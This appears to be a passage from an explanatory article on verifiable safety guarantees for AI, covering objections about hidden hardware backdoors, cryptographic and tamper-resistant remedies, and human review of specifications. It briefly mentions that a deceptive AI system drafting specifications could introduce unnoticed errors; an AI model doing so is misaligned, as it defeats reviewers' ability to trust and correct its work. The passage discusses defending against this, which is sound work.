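Dalrymple and colleagues expect people who don't trust one another to be able to check the same guarantee. Dickson accepts that a computer can check the logic of a proof, but asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them matches the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. He concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

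Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and tamper-resistant hardware. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a file since its developer signed it, but a compromised chip could still run a different file. She acknowledges that users would have to trust the hardware. In her 2026 plan, she treats the problem as unsolved and lists techniques that need further work, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

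People also have to check the world model and the specification. Ammann expects AI to write more and more of the proofs, and argues that people should then focus on the specifications and assumptions behind them. She wants AI to help draft these too, but warns against automating the work completely, because a mistaken or deceptive system could then introduce errors that nobody notices. The programme is therefore funding tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. It is also looking for ways to let the people affected by a system help decide how much risk is acceptable, which formal verification cannot determine.
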